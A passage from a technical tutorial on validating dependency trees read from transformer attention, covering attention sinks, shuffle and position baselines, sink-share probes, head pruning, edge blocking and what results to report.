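Head A's raw tree is a star around BOS before and after every shuffle, so its shape contains no information about the items. With BOS excluded as a parent, S2 always gets the right parent because it has only one candidate, while S3 gets it in half of all shuffles and S4 in a third. The average UUAS is therefore 61%, and this, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging the corrected tree's 100%.

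To decide whether the real score $T$ is unusually high, we can use the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies to randomized models. For $B$ shuffles with scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048. In head A, one shuffle in six yields a perfect tree, so $p$ is about 0.17 however many shuffles we run. A single four-item tree is too small to be convincing. If the trees of two independent texts of this kind were both recovered perfectly, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 36.

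If the researcher chose the best of 144 heads, they must repeat that selection in every shuffle, since the best of 144 shuffled heads will also score well. With value-norm weighting, the shuffle should move the attention weights but leave each item's value vector's length in place, which shows how much of the tree comes from the lengths.

### Position-only baselines

A head can beat the shuffle without tracking any structure, by always attending to the previous item. In the worked example, linking each item to the one before it recovers one of the three edges, and linking everything to S1 recovers two. A corrected tree with a UUAS of 67% would be no better than linking everything to S1, a rule that ignores the text.

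A stricter baseline replaces each row with the head's average row for the same position, computed over other texts. This keeps the sink and the head's positional pattern but removes whatever depends on the particular text. It works best when the texts have the same number of items, as the number lists do.

Trees from long reasoning traces need this control because position affects the scores in two opposing ways. *Thought Anchors* explains that a later sentence shares attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but is also closer to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. The paper leaves out pairs of sentences that are close together and makes no further correction. Its exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated the results.

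For a product of several attention tables, the baseline has to be a product too. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives a formula for the influence of a token at relative position $x$ on the last token when attention is perfectly even in all $H$ layers and there is no residual connection:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{x}\Big)^{H-1}$$

Integrating this gives the first tenth of the text 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 60% after three. A tree with most of its edges near the start of the prompt may reflect only this growing influence of early text.

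### A probe that sees only the sink share

A probe can predict a label from the sink share even when the sink share contains no information about which items are linked. In head A, the sink shares of S2, S3 and S4 are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. S2 and S3 are one step below the root and S4 is two steps below it, so a probe with a cut-off at 0.85 would predict all three depths correctly without any information about their parents.

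A second proposal is therefore to train the same probe separately on the sink shares, the renormalized weights, and both. If the probe does as well on the sink shares alone as on both, its score isn't evidence of a recovered tree.

A good result from the sink shares isn't necessarily an artefact. BERT's direct-object head gives [SEP] less attention when it detects a link, so its sink share can indicate which words are objects, though not which verb each belongs to.

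The test is not very informative for the number lists. MechanisticProbe uses only the last token's row, which has one sink share per layer for the whole list, and every list has exactly $k$ useful numbers. The sink share is therefore the same for useful and useless numbers, so the probe can do no better than chance. The test is more informative when a method uses a separate row for each item, or when the proportion of useful statements varies between texts.

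### Settings fixed on held-out texts

Four corrections, three sink thresholds and 144 heads give 1,728 ways to extract a tree from the same sentence. Some will match the correct tree by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the correction, threshold, layers and heads on one set of texts, and score the result once on another. All the rows of a text should go in the same set, because they share their words and their sink.

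Yang and Song's study of how sinks form is a good model for this. They kept each prompt's data in a single group and used only training data to fit and select their predictors. In their gpt-oss experiment, they fixed the layer, direction and size of the change to the hidden states before evaluating it on 30 separate prompts.

Testing on held-out texts helps rule out a correction that scores well only by chance, but it doesn't reveal a bias that the held-out texts share with the texts used to choose the correction. If the correct parent is usually the first item in both sets, a correction that favours the first item will score well on both.

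### Pruning heads in MechanisticProbe

A tree can pass all these controls and still have no effect on the model's answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Coconut, a method that trains a model to replace written reasoning steps with hidden vectors. On a task about paths through a graph, the vectors seem to show the model considering several nodes and then settling on the right ones, but a control model that used fixed, learned tokens instead showed the same pattern. Removing the vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy on this task only from 98.0% to 97.8%, although it lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%.

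Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses the attention they had probed by pruning heads from their fine-tuned models. They sorted the heads by the position entropy and size entropy described earlier. Let $\bar a_p$ be the average weight that the last token gives to the number in position $p$, over all test lists, and $\bar b_s$ the average weight it gives to the $s$-th smallest number. The two entropies are

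$$H_{\text{pos}} = -\sum_{p=1}^{16} \bar a_p \log_2 \bar a_p, \qquad H_{\text{size}} = -\sum_{s=1}^{16} \bar b_s \log_2 \bar b_s$$

Position entropy and size entropy both have a maximum of 4 bits, which a head reaches when its average attention is even. Suppose a head gives the first number 0.95 of its attention and spreads the rest evenly. Its position entropy is 0.48 bits, but its size entropy is 4 bits because the lists are in random order. A head that always gives 0.95 to the second-smallest number instead has a size entropy of 0.48 bits and a position entropy of 4 bits. First-token sink heads therefore have low position entropy, as does any head that attends to another fixed position.

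Removing the 10% of heads (about 14) with the lowest size entropy sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy hardly changed it. Hou and colleagues conclude that the probe scores and the model's performance are causally related, and that the model reasons by following the tree.

The experiment shows only that the model needs heads that respond to the size of the numbers. Any method of finding the $k$-th smallest number would need such heads, whether or not it followed the tree. Pruning also removes a head's effect on every token, while the probe uses only the last token's row. Hou and colleagues don't report probe scores for the pruned models, so the link between the scores and accuracy is an inference.

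They also don't report the effect of removing random heads. Removing four times as many position heads did no harm, which is a partial substitute because it shows that the damage doesn't come from losing just any 14 heads. But the two groups may be in different layers, and some layers matter more than others.

*Thought Anchors* describes a better-matched comparison in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, all of which focus on a few particular sentences, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing that many heads in those layers, regardless of what the heads did. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also removed heads at random in their tests of inactive heads.

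#### Correlations with accuracy

For LLaMA on ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues relied instead on the correlations of accuracy with $S_{P1}$ (0.27) and $S_{P2}$ (0.71). Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 8% and 51% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. The two scores were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.0001).

They also negated one useless statement in each problem, which leaves the right answer unchanged. After the change, accuracy fell by around 10% in samples where $S_{P2}$ was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high.

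Like the correlations, this result could simply reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Comparing only problems with the same number of statements would remove one source of these differences. Repeating the calculation with filtered and renormalized attention would show whether the sink share contributes to the correlation.

### Blocking single edges

The most specific test of an edge is to stop one item from attending to another and measure how the output changes. Setting the score $z_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax makes the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ zero, but the softmax then redistributes the freed weight to the other tokens. If we block S4 from attending to S2 in head A, the weight on BOS rises from 0.90 to 0.957. When BOS's value vector isn't negligible, this extra weight also changes the output, so the test no longer measures the edge alone. Subtracting $\alpha_{ij}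 v_j W_O$ from the head's output removes the edge's contribution without changing the other weights in that row.

Blocking attention from one sentence to another doesn't stop information from passing between them indirectly. *CASE* (2026) explains this for a method that prevents a model's answer from attending to the instructions, so that the answer has to depend on the written reasoning in between. If the mask covers every layer and head, the answer depends on the instructions only through the reasoning tokens. In the worked example, S3 may already contain some of S2's content, which S4 can still get by attending to S3. A small effect from blocking S2 therefore doesn't prove that S4 makes no use of S2.

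It also matters which layer the tree comes from. *METER* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about causes in a text, includes an experiment on Qwen3-4B that blocked the answer options from attending to the evidence. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 24 reduced accuracy at identifying causes from 0.827 to 0.579, while blocking it in all the later layers changed nothing. A tree extracted from those later layers could therefore match the evidence perfectly without affecting the answer.

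#### Sentences in a reasoning model

The attention-suppression experiment in *Thought Anchors* applies a similar test to 20 long solutions written by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. The researchers blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's token predictions changed in each following sentence.

In one solution, the model works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first gives 20, then gets 19 by another method, and then identifies and explains the discrepancy. Blocking the sentence that casts doubt on the first answer strongly affected both the sentence that gives the second answer and the later explanation. These links span dozens of sentences, so a rule that links only neighbouring sentences would miss them.

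This test is coarser than removing a single edge. Blocking a sentence for all later tokens also changes the vectors of the sentences in between, so its effect on a distant sentence may be indirect. The model also has to continue a text with one sentence hidden, which it never had to do in training.

To check the results, the researchers replaced sentences with ones of different meaning and let the model continue 100 times. The effects measured by replacement and by suppression agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The attention a sentence received from the most focused heads was no better a guide to its effect, with a correlation of 0.19 under suppression and 0.22 under replacement. Attention in these traces therefore only weakly indicates influence, even in the heads selected as most promising.

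#### Swaps that should make no difference

Blocking an edge shows that the model needs some information from it, but not which information. Brinkmann and colleagues also tested which information is passed, using their small model that finds paths through trees. They hypothesized that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. If so, replacing the head's output with its output for a different tree should not hurt the model's performance, as long as both trees have the same node in that position.

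They measured the result with a score based on the model's loss $L$:

$$\frac{L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The score is 1 if the swap doesn't raise the loss and 0 if it raises the loss to $L_{\text{random}}$. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers failed the test, so the hypothesis doesn't describe everything they do.

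This test gives stronger evidence for a tree than pruning does, because it would fail if the head carried other information that the answer needed. But it is harder to apply to a large model, where many heads may share a step.

#### Comparing edges with non-edges

The effect of blocking an edge supports that edge only if blocking other links has a smaller effect. For each edge in the extracted tree, a researcher can test this by blocking a link outside the tree that has a similar attention weight and spans a similar distance. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) uses a related comparison for graphs of internal features in GPT-2 Medium. Interventions guided by its graphs scored 5.65 on the paper's measure of downstream effects, while a random baseline scored 1.03. The graphs' nodes aren't tokens and their edges don't come from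 attention, but the same comparison would work for an attention tree.

When two corrections disagree, the disputed edges are the most useful ones to test. If one tree links S4 to S2 and the other links it to S3, blocking each edge in turn shows which one affects S4 more. This test doesn't require knowing the correct tree, so it can't favour the correction that gives the expected answer.

### What to report

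*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, how uncertain the result is, which alternatives they tested and whether the claim is causal. For a tree extracted from attention, a useful report would include:

- the model, the layers and heads used, and whether the text began with a BOS token;
- the sink tokens, their share of attention in each layer, and the lengths of their value vectors;
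- the correction and threshold, and the texts used to choose them;
- whether renormalization came before or after averaging heads, and how many rows the filter discarded;
- the score of every tree tried, including the raw one, with the variation between texts;
- the scores of the shuffle, the position-only baselines and the probe that sees only sink shares;
- the effect of blocking the tree's edges, compared with matched links outside the tree.

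The table below shows part of such a report for heads A and B of the worked example. The raw and norm-weighted trees allow BOS as a parent, and the other two exclude it. For the norm-weighted tree, the transformed vectors have length 1 for the items and 0.05 for BOS, and vectors from different heads are perpendicular.

| Tree | UUAS | Average UUAS after shuffling | Parent of S3 | Parent of S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
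| Raw average | 0% | 0% | BOS | BOS |
| Filtered, then averaged | 100% | 61% | S1 | S2 |
| Renormalized in each head, then averaged | 33% | 61% | S2 | S3 |
| Norm-weighted | 67% | 50% | S1 | BOS |
| *Link to the previous item* | 33% | | S2 | S3 |
| *Link to the first item* | 67% | | S1 | S1 |

The renormalized tree links each item to the previous one. This suggests that renormalization amplified the idle head's leftover preference for recent items, and checking head B's sink share would confirm it. The norm-weighted tree agrees with the filtered one except at S4, where the sink share is highest and BOS's short vector still outweighs the correct parent. If excluding BOS makes these two trees agree, as it does here, the sink caused the difference. If they still disagree in a real model, the lengths or directions of the items' own vectors probably explain it.

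If all three corrected trees agree, the result doesn't depend on the choice of correction. The model still might not use that tree, since all three start from the same attention weights and can share the same positional bias. If the trees disagree, the one with the highest UUAS isn't necessarily right. In this example, the next step would be to block S4's links to S2 and S3 separately and see which has the larger effect.
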